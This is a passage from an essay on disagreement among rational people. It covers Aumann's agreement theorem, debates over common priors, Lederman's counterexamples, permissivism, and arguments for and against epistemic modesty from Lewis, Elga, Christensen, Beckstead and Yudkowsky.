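Hédoin raises a separate objection about social events. Suppose Ann and Bob have lost each other in a town, and each has to guess whether the other will go to the station or the café. A rule for choosing priors might require them to treat both places as equally likely. But where Bob goes depends on where he expects Ann to go, so she should use the rule only if she thinks he will use it too. Hédoin finds it more plausible that people share such priors because they belong to the same community. If everyone in the town knows that lost friends meet at the station, Ann and Bob will both expect to meet there. But then their common prior comes from their culture, and rationality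 alone doesn't require it.

### Was there ever a prior stage?

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, asked what a prior is supposed to be. It might be the credence that people actually held before they received any private information. For the doctors Ames and Boyd, this would be their credence before they saw their test results. But nothing guarantees that people agreed at that time, or that they knew each other's credences.

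Alternatively, there may have been no earlier time, and the model describes only what people now believe about the world, about each other's beliefs, and so on. The prior is then just a convenient way to write down those beliefs, and Gul argued that it has no meaning of its own. This seems closer to the situation of two adults arguing about politics, who have never both been completely ignorant of the subject.

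Aumann replied in the same year that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. He proved that people have a common prior if they both would have the same credences whenever they had the same information and condition on whatever they learn. This holds even if they never lived through a prior stage. Hédoin objects that the first condition is Harsanyi's principle again. He is right that the proof gives no new reason to accept that principle, but it does show that a common prior doesn't require an actual prior stage.

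There are other ways to make sense of priors without an earlier stage. Lederman mentions that a prior can describe a person's dispositions, meaning the credences she would have with less information. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) restates the assumption without an earlier stage, and the test based on bets also uses only present beliefs.

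However, a limited set of present beliefs can't reveal whether people have a common prior. In *Approximately Common Priors*, Lipman (1995) showed that if people have different priors that give positive probability to the same states, then people with a common prior could have the same beliefs as them up to any finite level of beliefs about beliefs. We could ask what Ann thinks, what Bob thinks she thinks, and so on for a thousand questions, and the answers would still be consistent with a common prior.

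### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) gives a reason for common priors that doesn't rely on Harsanyi's principle. Hanson starts with where a person's prior came from. If you learned that an experimenter had altered your brain to make you believe that fleas sing, you would probably think it irrational to keep this belief. Hanson suggests that it might also be irrational to be more optimistic than your sister just because you inherited different genes.

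Standard models can't represent this thought, because each person's prior is the same in every state, so nobody can be unsure what it is. Hanson therefore adds an imaginary earlier stage, when a person doesn't yet know which prior she or anyone else will receive. Her pre-prior consists of the probabilities she would assign at that stage to each possible combination of facts about the world and people's priors.

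Hanson then requires people to be pre-rational, which means that their priors and pre-priors must agree once both take account of the same information. If q is Ann's pre-prior and p is the prior she receives, then for any claim E:

> q(E, given that Ann receives p and Bob receives p′) = p(E)

Suppose Ann and Bob are astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Ann's prior gives this a probability of 80% and Bob's gives it 20%. Ann accepts that they could just as easily have received each other's priors. If she is pre-rational, her pre-prior must look like this:

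| | Infinite universe | Finite universe |
|---|---|---|
| Ann receives 80%, Bob receives 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Ann receives 20%, Bob receives 80% | 10% | 40% |

The first row uses Ann's actual prior, which gives an infinite universe a probability of 80%. The second uses the prior she would have had if hers and Bob's had been swapped, which gives it 20%. The columns therefore give Ann an 80% chance of receiving the prior that favours infinity if the universe is infinite, but only a 20% chance if it is finite. So she must believe that whatever gave her a prior depended on the size of the universe, and that it tended to give Bob the wrong prior. If Bob is pre-rational, he must believe the reverse.

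But a child's chance of inheriting a gene for optimism doesn't depend on whether the universe is infinite, and her brother's chance is the same as hers. If Ann accepts that her prior arose in this way, the universe must be equally likely to be infinite in both rows. Pre-rationality then requires the two priors to be the same. Hanson thinks culture raises the same problem, because we have little reason to think some children are better than others at copying the adults whose priors are most accurate. A child might learn more from the adults around her, but that would be a difference in information, not in priors.

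Hanson shows that the result still holds if everyone conditions on background knowledge of genetics. This addresses a possible objection to using genetics at the imaginary earlier stage, which is that we learn about it long after we acquire our priors.

### Where a critic can resist

The blog post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* summarises the condition as requiring people to treat the details of their own creation like an update. It calls the argument interesting but "not clearly right".

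The condition is very strong, because it applies to every prior a person might have received. Suppose Ann admits that an experimenter might have made her certain that fleas sing. To be pre-rational, she has to say that if he had, fleas would sing. It is much more sensible to say that she would have been wrong. So a person whose actual prior is perfectly reasonable can fail Hanson's standard merely because she admits that she might have been brainwashed.

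A critic could require the condition to hold only for the priors that people actually received. Ann's pre-prior could then give an infinite universe a probability of 80% in both rows. She could believe that she received her prior by pure chance, and that she would have been mistaken if she had received Bob's. Bob's pre-prior could likewise give an infinite universe 20% in both rows. They would agree about where their priors came from and still disagree about whether the universe is infinite.

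Hanson could answer that this only moves the problem to the pre-priors, since Ann has no reason to think that hers came from a better source than Bob's. The critic can reply that every justification has to stop somewhere, and that Ann can't check all of her beliefs without relying on some of them. I think both have a point, but Hanson's is stronger when we can identify the accident behind a belief. If Ann learns that she favours an infinite universe only because of which gene she happened to inherit, she has a good reason to trust that opinion less. The argument is much harder to apply to her whole way of reasoning, because she needs it to judge whether any origin was a good one.

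The argument also doesn't determine which prior Ann and Bob should share. If they both give up their own, they still have to choose another.

### Common priors without agreement

Lederman takes a different approach. He accepts for the sake of argument that rational people have a common prior, and shows that they can still agree to disagree. He focuses on four of the theorem's unstated assumptions:

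- It is common knowledge which prior people share.
- It is common knowledge that everyone conditions on their evidence.
- It is common knowledge that everyone has positive introspection, meaning that if they know something, they know that they know it.
- It is common knowledge that everyone's evidence is true.

In a version of his first example, Ann and Bob consider whether the roll of a six-sided die is even. Ann treats all six rolls as equally likely, then learns whether the roll is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}. One roll in each pair is even, so her credence is always 1/2. Bob learns whether the roll is low or high, but his prior includes a superstition about fives, which affects his credence only when the roll is high.

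| Roll | Bob's prior | Bob's cell | Bob's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | All rolls equally likely | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 5 is four times as likely as any other roll | {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 |

After a high roll, Bob assigns probability 1/6 to 4, 4/6 to 5 and 1/6 to 6, so his credence that the roll is even is again 1/3. It is therefore common knowledge that Ann's credence is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3.

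Suppose the die shows 1. Ann and Bob then have the same prior, and both have conditioned on it correctly. Ann even knows that they have the same prior, because she knows the roll is low. But Bob can't rule out a 3, and if the roll were 3, Ann couldn't rule out a 4, so she wouldn't know which prior he had. Their shared prior therefore isn't common knowledge, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Aumann argued in 1987 that priors must always be common knowledge. If Ann were unsure of Bob's prior, he said, the description of each state would be incomplete, and we should split the states until each one specified it. But Lederman's states already specify Bob's prior, which isn't the same in all of them.

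One might reply that Bob is irrational after a high roll, so Ann and Bob disagree only because they lack common knowledge that both are rational. Lederman has another example in which two people have common knowledge that they share a prior and condition on it, but not of which prior it is. Their credences still differ, at 2/3 and 1/2. He thinks rational people could easily be in this position. Even if there is only one rational prior, it might depend on undiscovered physical facts, or be as hard to work out as a difficult mathematical truth.

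### Blurred vision and false beliefs

The example for positive introspection is about eyesight. An experimenter rolls a die to choose one of six rectangles and shows it to Clarisse from a distance. She can't detect differences of less than 0.6 cm in height or width. Walter knows how the experiment works but doesn't see the rectangle.

| Rectangle (cm) | What it might be, for all Clarisse knows |
|---|---|
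| 10 × 10 | Itself or 10.5 × 10.5 |
| 10 × 11 | Itself or 10.5 × 10.5 |
| 10.5 × 10.5 | Itself, 10 × 10, 10 × 11 or 11 × 10.5 |
| 11 × 10.5 | Itself, 11.5 × 10, 11.5 × 11 or 10.5 × 10.5 |
| 11.5 × 10 | Itself or 11 × 10.5 |
| 11.5 × 11 | Itself or 11 × 10.5 |

The claim is that the rectangle is one of the four extreme ones, whose widths or heights are at the ends of the range (10 × 10, 10 × 11, 11.5 × 10 and 11.5 × 11). Walter's credence is 4/6. Clarisse's is 1/2, because half the rectangles she considers possible are extreme whatever she sees. Both can work this out in advance, so they agree to disagree even though they share a prior and have no false evidence.

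Clarisse lacks positive introspection. When she sees the 10 × 10 rectangle, she knows that it isn't 11 × 10.5. But for all she knows it is 10.5 × 10.5, and if it were, she wouldn't know that it isn't 11 × 10.5. So she doesn't know that she knows it. Lederman also has a version in which Clarisse does have positive introspection on that occasion, and they still disagree because Walter can't be sure that she has it.

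Disagreement is easiest to understand when people might have false evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob both start with a credence of 70% that Ann's front door is locked. Ann then remembers locking it and becomes certain that it is locked. Bob thinks she would be just as certain if she had forgotten to lock it, so he stays at 70%. Her memory is correct, and both of them have conditioned on what they believe. They can keep telling each other their credences without either of them changing their mind.

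The philosopher John Collins had argued against cases of this kind, holding that a rational person can't give a positive prior probability to a situation in which she knows she would have a false belief. Lederman replies that people have to plan on trusting their later credences only if they are sure that their later evidence will be true. Collins's worry still has some force, because if Ann knew beforehand that she would be certain regardless of whether she had locked the door, she shouldn't give that certainty much weight.

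The averaging in Aumann's proof limits the size of some of these disagreements. Suppose Ann always reasons as the theorem requires, but within the common cell their prior gives a 5% probability to states in which Bob uses another prior, fails to condition or relies on false evidence. Aumann's steps still work for the other 95%, so their credences can differ by at most five percentage points. In the door example, the prior gives a 30% chance that Ann is wrong, and the credences differ by the maximum of 30 points. Slight doubts about other people's reasoning can therefore explain only slight disagreements. If two scientists with a common prior differ by 50 points, they must have much more serious doubts about each other or be very unsure which prior they share.

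Joseph Halpern and Willemien Kets found that ambiguous language can also lead people with a common prior to agree to disagree. For example, suppose a referee announces that a die roll was "high". Ann takes this to mean 4, 5 or 6, and Bob takes it to mean 5 or 6, so her credence that the roll was a 6 is 1/3 and his is 1/2. If each is sure of their own reading, hearing the other's number won't change their minds. According to Wikipedia's summary, ambiguity is a more restrictive assumption than different priors, so it can't explain every disagreement that different priors can. Ann and Bob could end their dispute by asking what the referee meant, so ambiguity is a poor explanation for disputes that continue after people have defined their terms.

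### One rational answer or several

Lederman's examples are meant to defend the uniqueness thesis, the claim that a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to a proposition. For Bayesians, this means that there is a single rational prior, which everyone should condition on their evidence.

Aumann's theorem seems to provide an argument against uniqueness. If there is only one rational prior, all rational people share it, so they can't agree to disagree. But scientists who have read each other's work for decades still disagree about theories, and jurors who have debated honestly still disagree about verdicts. They don't seem irrational, and if they aren't, there must be more than one rational prior.

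A defender of uniqueness could say that some of these scientists and jurors are irrational. Lederman thinks this sets the standard too high, since they are making about as good an effort as people can. He finds it more promising for the defender to deny that they have common knowledge of each other's credences. But his examples show that the defender needs neither reply, because even people who share the one rational prior and have common knowledge of each other's credences can disagree if any of the four hidden assumptions fails.

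This defence works only when people have different evidence, as they do in all of these examples. If two jurors had exactly the same evidence but different credences, uniqueness would still imply that at least one of them wasn't fully rational. Defenders of uniqueness therefore have to say that jurors who sat through the same trial had different evidence. This is often plausible, because one juror may have spent years working with the police and another may have known someone who confessed to a crime he didn't commit. Neither could list everything these experiences taught them.

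Permissivists reject uniqueness because they think the same evidence can permit more than one fully rational credence, so they don't need to look for hidden differences in evidence. Suppose one juror's prior for the defendant's guilt is 20% and another's is 50%, and both agree that the evidence is 16 times as likely if the defendant is guilty. The first juror should now be 80% sure of guilt, and the second 94% sure. If they need to be 90% sure to convict, only the second will vote to convict. A permissivist can say that both have reasoned perfectly, provided that both priors were reasonable.

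This difference would matter less with more evidence. If the evidence were 1,000 times as likely given guilt as given innocence, both jurors would be more than 99% sure. Aumann recalls that the statistician Leonard Savage liked to point out that all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. Permissivism is therefore most convincing when evidence is scarce. When people still disagree after seeing a lot of evidence, permissivists have to suppose that those people started with very different priors, or that they also disagree about what the evidence shows.

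Permissivists also have to explain why a juror should keep her prior if she accepts that the other juror's is just as reasonable. Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg, in *Common Priors*, say it would be strange if rational beliefs could depend on seemingly arbitrary features of where a person started. The first juror can answer that, by her own credence of 80%, she should expect moving to 94% to increase her squared error by about 0.02. But the second juror, by his own credence of 94%, should expect the same increase from moving to 80%.

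## The case for deferring to informed consensus

An outsider who knew only that the two jurors had been equally reliable in the past would have no reason to side with either. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should take this outsider's view of their own disagreements. His reason is that everyone's judgement is unreliable, and taking account of other people's judgements makes it more accurate, often with much less effort than studying the question. The argument doesn't require ideal Bayesians or a common prior.

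Lewis defends a strong version of modesty. He thinks a person's credence on almost every question should depend mainly on what her epistemic peers and better-placed people believe. An epistemic peer is someone whose evidence and ability make them as likely as she is to be right on the question. He thinks her own conviction should count for no more than that of any other peer. Weaker versions of modesty are hard to deny. If you think the bins go out on Thursday but see on Tuesday that all your neighbours have put theirs out, you should at least wonder whether you have the wrong day.

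### The symmetry argument

Adam and Beatrice are peers at identifying trees. They have told each other everything they think bears on whether a certain tree is an oak, and they still disagree. Adam's credence is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%. Oliver hasn't seen the tree and knows only their credences and that they are peers. He has no reason to favour either of them, so he says 60%.

Lewis then imagines the same dispute over 10,000 trees. Suppose Adam's figure is right for half of them and Beatrice's for the other half, so that 80% of the first group and 40% of the second are oaks. Oliver can't tell which group a tree belongs to. His average squared error is 0.24 if he always says 60%, and 0.28 if he always sides with Adam or always sides with Beatrice.

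Adam could do as well as Oliver by giving the same answer. He may feel that, unlike Oliver, he knows why the shape of the leaves is so convincing. But Beatrice has heard about the leaves and isn't convinced, and Adam accepts that she is as good a judge as he is. He has no more reason to think that she is misjudging the evidence than that he is.

Suppose Adam moves to 60%, looks at the leaves again, and goes back up to 70%. Lewis says this counts Adam's evidence twice. Adam's original 80% already reflected his reading of the leaves, and it went into the 60%. At 70%, he gives his own view three times as much weight as Beatrice's, and his average squared error over the 10,000 trees would be 0.25.

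Lewis adds that Oliver could make money from any gap between them. He could pay Beatrice 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the tree is an oak, then sell it to Adam for 75 cents, gaining 30 cents whatever the tree is. Adam and Beatrice therefore lose money between them by disagreeing, but this doesn't show that they should meet in the middle, because Oliver would also gain nothing if they both settled on 80%.

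### What Aumann's theorem adds

If Adam and Beatrice met the conditions of Aumann's theorem, they would have to end up with the same credence. But the theorem doesn't specify which one, and it needn't be the average of the credences they started with, as the case of Ames and Boyd showed.

Lewis concedes in his notes that straight averaging doesn't quite work, and gives an example from Hal Finney. Two people each see a different one of two tossed coins and estimate the probability that both landed heads. Each sees heads, so each says 1/2. The average is 1/2, but once they hear each other's estimates they should both be certain, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0.

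In these cases each person's number reflects evidence that the other lacks. Averaging is easier to defend when people have already shared their evidence and differ only in how they weigh it, as Adam and Beatrice do. Lewis recommends meeting in the middle even if they can't talk, which is harder to defend. For example, two people who had each seen the coin of unknown bias land heads should have moved up from 2/3 to 3/4, not stayed at their average of 2/3.

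The theorem also gives Adam no reason to defer to thousands of botanists he has never met, since he and they don't satisfy its conditions. To defer to them, he needs evidence that they are more likely than he is to be right about trees, which is much easier to get.

### How much weight each person deserves

When people guess how many sweets are in a jar, some guess too high and others too low, and the average is usually closer to the true number than almost any single guess. If the guesses are unbiased and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n guesses has a standard error of σ/√n. With a σ of 200 sweets, the average of ten guesses is typically off by about 63, and the average of a hundred by 20. Averaging helps less when people make the same mistakes.

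Lewis thinks credences can behave in the same way. He imagines a population of ideal reasoners who all hold the right credence, then lose some of their abilities overnight and forget what they believed. Their new credences are like readings from faulty instruments. To recover the right one, they could look at where their opinions now cluster, whether the least damaged reasoners lean one way, and which groups have picked up a known bias.

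Equal weights are best only if the instruments are equally good. Suppose two unbiased estimates have independent errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the first gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the combined estimate has a variance of w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂². This is smallest when

> w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Say Ann's guesses about jars have a standard deviation of 30 and Bob's have one of 60. The variances are 900 and 3,600, so Ann's guess should get a weight of 3,600/4,500, or 0.8. If she says 500 and he says 600, their best estimate is 520. Its standard deviation is about 27, slightly better than Ann's alone. A plain average of the two guesses would have a standard deviation of about 34, which is worse than using Ann's guess alone.

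But Ann shouldn't ignore ten people like Bob. The average of their guesses has a standard deviation of 19, so the formula gives her own guess a weight of only 0.29, even though she is twice as accurate as any of them. Lewis similarly argues that the world's leading authority on a subject should still defer somewhat to lesser experts.

He compares an ordinary person facing an expert to a sundial beside an atomic clock. A sundial that is typically ten minutes off should get a weight of about 1% against a wristwatch that is typically one minute off, and practically none against an atomic clock. So when a layperson disagrees with a much better-placed expert, both should conclude that the expert is right rather than split the difference.

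### The equal-weight view

Philosophers had reached a similar position by a different argument. According to the equal-weight view, a peer's credence deserves as much weight as one's own. Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this view with an example about horse races. You and a friend judge which horse won each race, and you have no reason to think that either of you is the better judge. Suppose you disagree about 100 races and could reasonably be 70% confident each time that you were right. You should then expect to have been right in about 70 of the disputes and infer that you are the better judge, even though you haven't seen any official results. Elga thinks this inference would be absurd, and concludes that you should have been 50% confident each time.

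His exact statement of the view is that your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the issue through, to being right if the two of you disagreed in these circumstances. This doesn't mention averaging. If you knew that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and the day was hot, that probability might be 80%. The same rule covers people who are better or worse placed than you.

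In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) argues that any reason for blaming the other person for a disagreement must be independent of the reasoning in dispute. Otherwise we could dismiss any critic simply for disagreeing with us. Suppose two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Both should now find the two answers about equally likely. But if the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first could have stuck to $43, because he has compared his answer with the total, a check that almost never fails, and she evidently hasn't. His reason doesn't rest only on $450 looking wrong to him.

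He also argues for moving about halfway toward the view of an equally reliable colleague. A doctor is 65% confident in diagnosis A, and a colleague is 65% confident in the only alternative, B. If the colleague has proved slightly more reliable over the years, the patient would want the treatment for B, so the doctor should move more than halfway. It would be strange if the doctor should move much less for a colleague who was exactly as reliable.

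The equal weight view is hard to turn into a formula. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) found that the most obvious Bayesian versions are untenable. Wilson, in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, objects that the result can depend on whether people compromise before or after they get new evidence. Suppose Adam and Beatrice learn something that is four times as likely if the tree is an oak. They end up at 86% if they have already averaged their credences, but at 83% if they average them afterwards.

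The more common complaint is that the view would leave people with no opinions on anything controversial. Elga replies that we seldom regard our opponents on such questions as peers. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. If Ann set aside her views on all of these questions, she would have too little information to judge Beth's reliability.

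This makes the view easier to follow, but it also lets Beth dismiss Ann on the same grounds, and it means that people defer mostly to those who already agree with them. Elga accepts this, but thinks people with more limited differences should still defer to each other far more than they do. The symmetry argument is less favourable to Ann, because an outsider with no political opinions who knew that the two women were equally clever and well informed would have no reason to favour her. The philosopher Thomas Kelly rejects both versions because he thinks that someone who has in fact judged the evidence correctly may keep their view.

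### Adopting other people's standards

In *Common sense as a prior*, Nick Beckstead recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. This is less restrictive than adopting their present opinions, because you can disagree with nearly everyone if you know something that would change their minds. He suggests testing an unusual view by trying to persuade trustworthy people of it.

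Beckstead argues that we should choose whom to defer to by signs that many others would accept, such as academic or business success, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. His rough guide is the top 10% of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent. That group also has blind spots. But he thinks the exact choice of group usually matters little, because most people already defer to those they consider more trustworthy.

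He gives more weight to people's conclusions than to their arguments. Villagers in Java treated night blindness by dripping juice from a lamb's liver into a child's eyes, which puzzled visiting researchers until they saw that the villagers then fed the child the liver. Liver is rich in vitamin A, which cures the condition. The villagers were right that their treatment worked but wrong about which part of it did. Similarly, a student who lost a debate to the world's cleverest creationist should hardly change her mind about evolution, because she knows that people on either side could out-argue her.

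Beckstead thinks some people misuse Aumann's theorem. They meet a brilliant advocate of a very strange theory, remember that rational people can't agree to disagree, and move towards his view. But most others who are just as well qualified reject it, so taking disagreement seriously means giving the theory less weight.

Beckstead considers his advice weakest when an unconventional bet has a huge potential upside, little downside, and a quick result. Some business ideas and scientific hypotheses are like this, and he thinks it may be worth trying a few of them even if nobody else is convinced.

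### "How are you better?"

Lewis's rule is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and be unsure if they don't. People who break it usually think they have a good reason.

The argument that seems decisive is often a simple one. Anyone who has taken an introductory economics course can explain that a minimum wage should reduce employment because employers won't pay workers more than their work is worth. Yet Lewis cites a poll of 38 American economists who were about evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. They all know the argument, so some of them presumably know something else that weakens it.

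Lewis advises people who think they have new evidence to estimate what the experts would believe if they saw it, taking into account that most people who think they have overturned a consensus are wrong. They should then show it to the experts. If the experts hardly change their minds, the evidence is probably weaker than it seemed.

People also often attack the experts themselves. Lewis answers with the question "How are you better?" Economists may predict badly and let their politics affect their work, but an amateur probably has no better record, has similar political biases, and knows less economics. Even a bias that affects only the experts may not cancel their advantage. For example, a drug company wants good results whether or not its drug works, but it can get them more easily if the drug does work. And if a whole profession is untrustworthy, well-informed people outside it may also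 disagree with the amateur.

Critics of modesty such as Eliezer Yudkowsky think that people can sometimes tell when the experts will be wrong. Lewis agrees that mavericks are sometimes right, but thinks that even the most admired ones resemble venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. He gives no figures for this impression, but if it is correct, a good contrarian's dissent should lower our confidence in the consensus but not make us reject it. Someone whose contrarian claims come true 30% of the time is well worth listening to, though the consensus is still more likely to be right.

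### Does modesty defeat itself?

Lewis acknowledges that only a minority of epistemologists accept a view like his, so a modest person should apparently defer to the majority and stop being modest. Brian Weatherson starts from the same problem for the equal-weight view, which is itself a philosophical position. In *No Hope for Conciliationism*, Dixon argues that philosophers should abandon all such views if the views almost certainly can't escape this problem.

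In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2007) concedes that any view telling people to give ground on everything fails, because it gives incoherent advice when people disagree about disagreement itself. He therefore makes an exception for that subject. To show that the exception isn't arbitrary, he imagines that *Consumer Reports* has ranked itself first among consumer magazines for twenty-eight years. This need not be favouritism, because if it recommended a rival magazine, readers couldn't follow all its advice whenever the two recommended different toasters.

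Lewis makes the same exception and admits that it is inelegant. He points out that milder forms of modesty have the same problem. He adds that many critics may be defending a right to stand firm without claiming that doing so makes people more accurate.

Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, thinks that the theory of modesty needs no exception for itself. He treats disagreement as one kind of higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliably a person is thinking. People short of oxygen feel clear-headed but make many mistakes, so someone who does a calculation and then learns that the room is low in oxygen should doubt the answer, even if it is correct. Philosophers likewise have good evidence that they often go wrong on difficult questions, and Christensen sees no reason to exempt the theory of modesty from the same doubt.

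In one thought experiment, a modest student called Modini meets more advanced students who hold that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence of their fallibility. Modini defers to them about this theory, but she still forms her beliefs modestly. She therefore holds beliefs that she thinks are irrational, which many philosophers consider incoherent.

One defence of the modest person is that she would rather be accurate than rational, and expects modest beliefs to be more accurate. Christensen replies that a modest student might also defer to a bad theory of accuracy. Suppose he measures error by the distance between a credence and the truth, without squaring it. If his credence is 75%, he should expect an error of 0.375 from keeping it and only 0.275 from raising it to 95%, so by his own theory he should expect to gain from overconfidence. Yet it is reasonable for him to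 stay at 75%, just as it is reasonable to have a credence of 60% in heads when a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time.

Christensen concludes that a belief's supposed irrationality isn't always a reason to change it. Lack of oxygen is a reason because it makes false beliefs likely, but failing a standard that tells people to ignore their own mistakes is not. *More hope for conciliationism*, a recent paper on the same dispute, argues that if higher-order evidence should affect our beliefs at all, we should probably also move toward the views of peers who disagree with us, in some form. Whether higher-order evidence should affect our beliefs is still an open question.

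The blog post *Epistemic modesty* raises a related problem. Someone who lowers her confidence because she might have made a mistake could also have made a mistake in working out how far to lower it. If she keeps correcting for this, she may end up believing very little. The post suggests that she could stop if the corrections added up to little enough, but says they probably would not, since a single confident peer can move her from 80% to 50%.

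These problems count more against modesty as a theory of rationality than as a way to be accurate. Whether combining opinions makes people more accurate is partly a factual question, and forecasting researchers are better placed to answer it than epistemologists. Beckstead quotes a 1989 review of forecasting research, which found that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy. A modest person can defer to these researchers without contradiction, at least on questions like those they have studied.

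### Religion and the choice of experts

Most people believe in God, most philosophers don't, and most philosophers of religion do. It isn't obvious which group a modest person should follow. Carl Shulman suspected that on such questions Lewis would either reach absurd conclusions or quietly abandon modesty, and encouraged him to publish his credences.

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| God exists | 10% |
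| People have libertarian free will (free choices that prior causes don't determine) | 10% |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.5% |
| Cold fusion has occurred | 1 in 100,000 |
| Extrasensory perception is real | 1 in a million |

Lewis gives little weight to the number of believers, because most of them didn't reach their belief independently. He also discounts the views of philosophers of religion, since people who already believe may be more likely to enter the field. He thinks more intelligent and better-informed people tend to be atheists, but he keeps his probability that God exists well above zero because some extremely capable people are religious. If the resurrection requires God, his figures imply a 5% chance that it happened, given that God exists.

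Both believers and atheists may find 10% absurd, but that is true of any intermediate figure. The result's heavy dependence on Lewis's discounts is more worrying. Someone who trusted philosophers of religion more could follow the same method and arrive at 40%. Lewis admits that such adjustments leave room for fudging and begin to look like an inside view.

Beckstead has the same difficulty. He argues that his approach doesn't favour belief in God. He cites a 1998 survey in which only 7% of respondents from the US National Academy of Sciences were believers, and his own impression that people who try hard to be accurate about religion are more often atheists. But he says these points feel "uncomfortably close to lousy contrarian excuses".

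Lewis replies that modesty can still be worth the effort when it is hard to tell who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that nobody could make a bomb vastly more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. An outsider who could see both sides might have noticed that the American and German governments, which had access to both groups, were acting as if the physicists were right. This would have taken much less time than learning nuclear physics. There is no comparable evidence about whom to trust on the existence of God, and nobody can check how often such claims are true when people give them a credence of 10%.

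## The case for trusting one's own reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and decision theorist, thinks people should rely on their own judgement much more than Lewis recommends. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), especially the chapter "Against Modest Epistemology", he argues that modesty has no sound basis in probability theory. He also argues that some experts have such poor incentives that an informed amateur can see when they are wrong. Philosophers who reject the equal-weight view argue separately that the evidence still matters after people have disagreed about it.

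### Thinking mostly about the question

Yudkowsky says that if he were designing a mind that he expected to make mistakes, he would have it spend most of its time thinking about the question itself, such as how Japan's interest rates affect its economy. It would spend less time assessing its own reliability and that of various authorities, and would judge its own failings by the same standards as other people's. It would then check these assessments against results, and would trust an adviser more if she was right more often than it had expected. It would only rarely ask how good it was at judging reliability.

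He points out that ideal Bayesians treat each other's credences as evidence, and that agreement is a by-product rather than their aim. The two people who had each seen the coin of unknown bias land heads already agreed, but both should still have become more confident after learning each other's credences. So Aumann's theorem doesn't directly support a policy of moving towards other people's opinions. A defender of modesty can answer that we often can't work out what evidence lies behind an opinion, and that averaging is a rough substitute.

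Yudkowsky also recommends betting, because a lost bet is hard to explain away. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, after they had ruled out 90% of its possible mass range. They found it in the remaining 10%. He concluded that theoretical physicists were more reliable than he had thought, and made no more bets of that kind.

### Rule M

Yudkowsky thinks that many arguments for modesty depend on a principle he calls Rule M. Under this rule, you judge your reliability only by the average for some broad class of people you belong to, and ignore whatever sets you apart. Suppose you think your way of forming beliefs is better than most people's. That puts you in the same class as religious fundamentalists and cranks, most of whom also believe that they are unlike the rest of it. Rule M then requires you to consider yourself exactly as reliable as the average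 member, even if you have studied probability and kept a record of your predictions.

He gives several examples of where this leads.

- **God.** If nobody may favour their own opinion, everyone should adopt the average human credence that God exists, which might be 80%. When Yudkowsky put this to someone who defended such a view, the answer was "Just no." But if that person may reject the majority view about God, Yudkowsky asks why he may not do the same about quantum mechanics.
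- **The superintelligence.** Many people have believed that they were far more intelligent than any human, and so far all of them have been wrong. Many were psychiatric patients. The first machine for which the belief was true would have to conclude that it was a patient too. It would remember engineers building it, but Rule M would forbid it to use this.
- **The dreamer.** People who are dreaming usually think they are awake. Since people sleep for about a third of their lives, you should now give a probability of about 33% to being asleep.

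The last figure is too high, because nobody dreams all night, but even 10% would be absurd for someone eating breakfast. The general fault of Rule M is that it requires people to ignore evidence, whereas a Bayesian conditions on everything she knows.

Few modest people would accept Rule M as stated. They can use a narrower class, such as people who have studied the subject, which is how Lewis got 10% for God instead of 80%. The superintelligence could likewise compare itself with others who had solved problems that no human could. Yudkowsky answers that choosing the class already requires trusting one's own judgement. If an atheist may defer to scientists about God, a believer may defer to priests. He has a point, since Lewis's figure for God depends heavily on whose opinions he discounts.

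The best reply from defenders of modesty is that people who make exceptions for themselves have a poor record. Yudkowsky often hears this as the question "But what if a crackpot said the same thing?" He answers with a saying among programmers that no one will ever invent a language in which it is hard to write bad code. Similarly, he argues, no rule of reasoning can stop a determined crank from misusing it, so we shouldn't choose our rules with cranks in mind. His answer is good if the aim is to restrain cranks, but less helpful to someone who is unsure whether they are a crank.

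Someone who rejects an expert consensus because he thinks he reasons better than the experts can make progress by asking how many mistaken people could say the same thing. Suppose 1,000 people reject a consensus for this reason, and 100 of them are right.

| What sets a person apart | Right | Wrong | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Has read about cognitive biases | 90 | 720 | 11% |
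| Has publicly out-predicted the experts | 50 | 9 | 85% |

Rule M gives all of these people 10%, which is nearly correct for the readers but badly wrong for the successful predictors. The numbers are invented, but many of the reasons people give for exempting themselves, such as intelligence, wide reading or a feeling of clarity, are common among people who are wrong.

### Markets and central banks

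Yudkowsky trusts an institution more when anyone who notices its mistakes can profit by correcting them. In an old joke, an economist sees a $20 bill on the pavement, and his colleague says it can't be real because someone would already have picked it up. Yudkowsky thinks the colleague would have a point if the bill had been lying in Grand Central Station for several hours.

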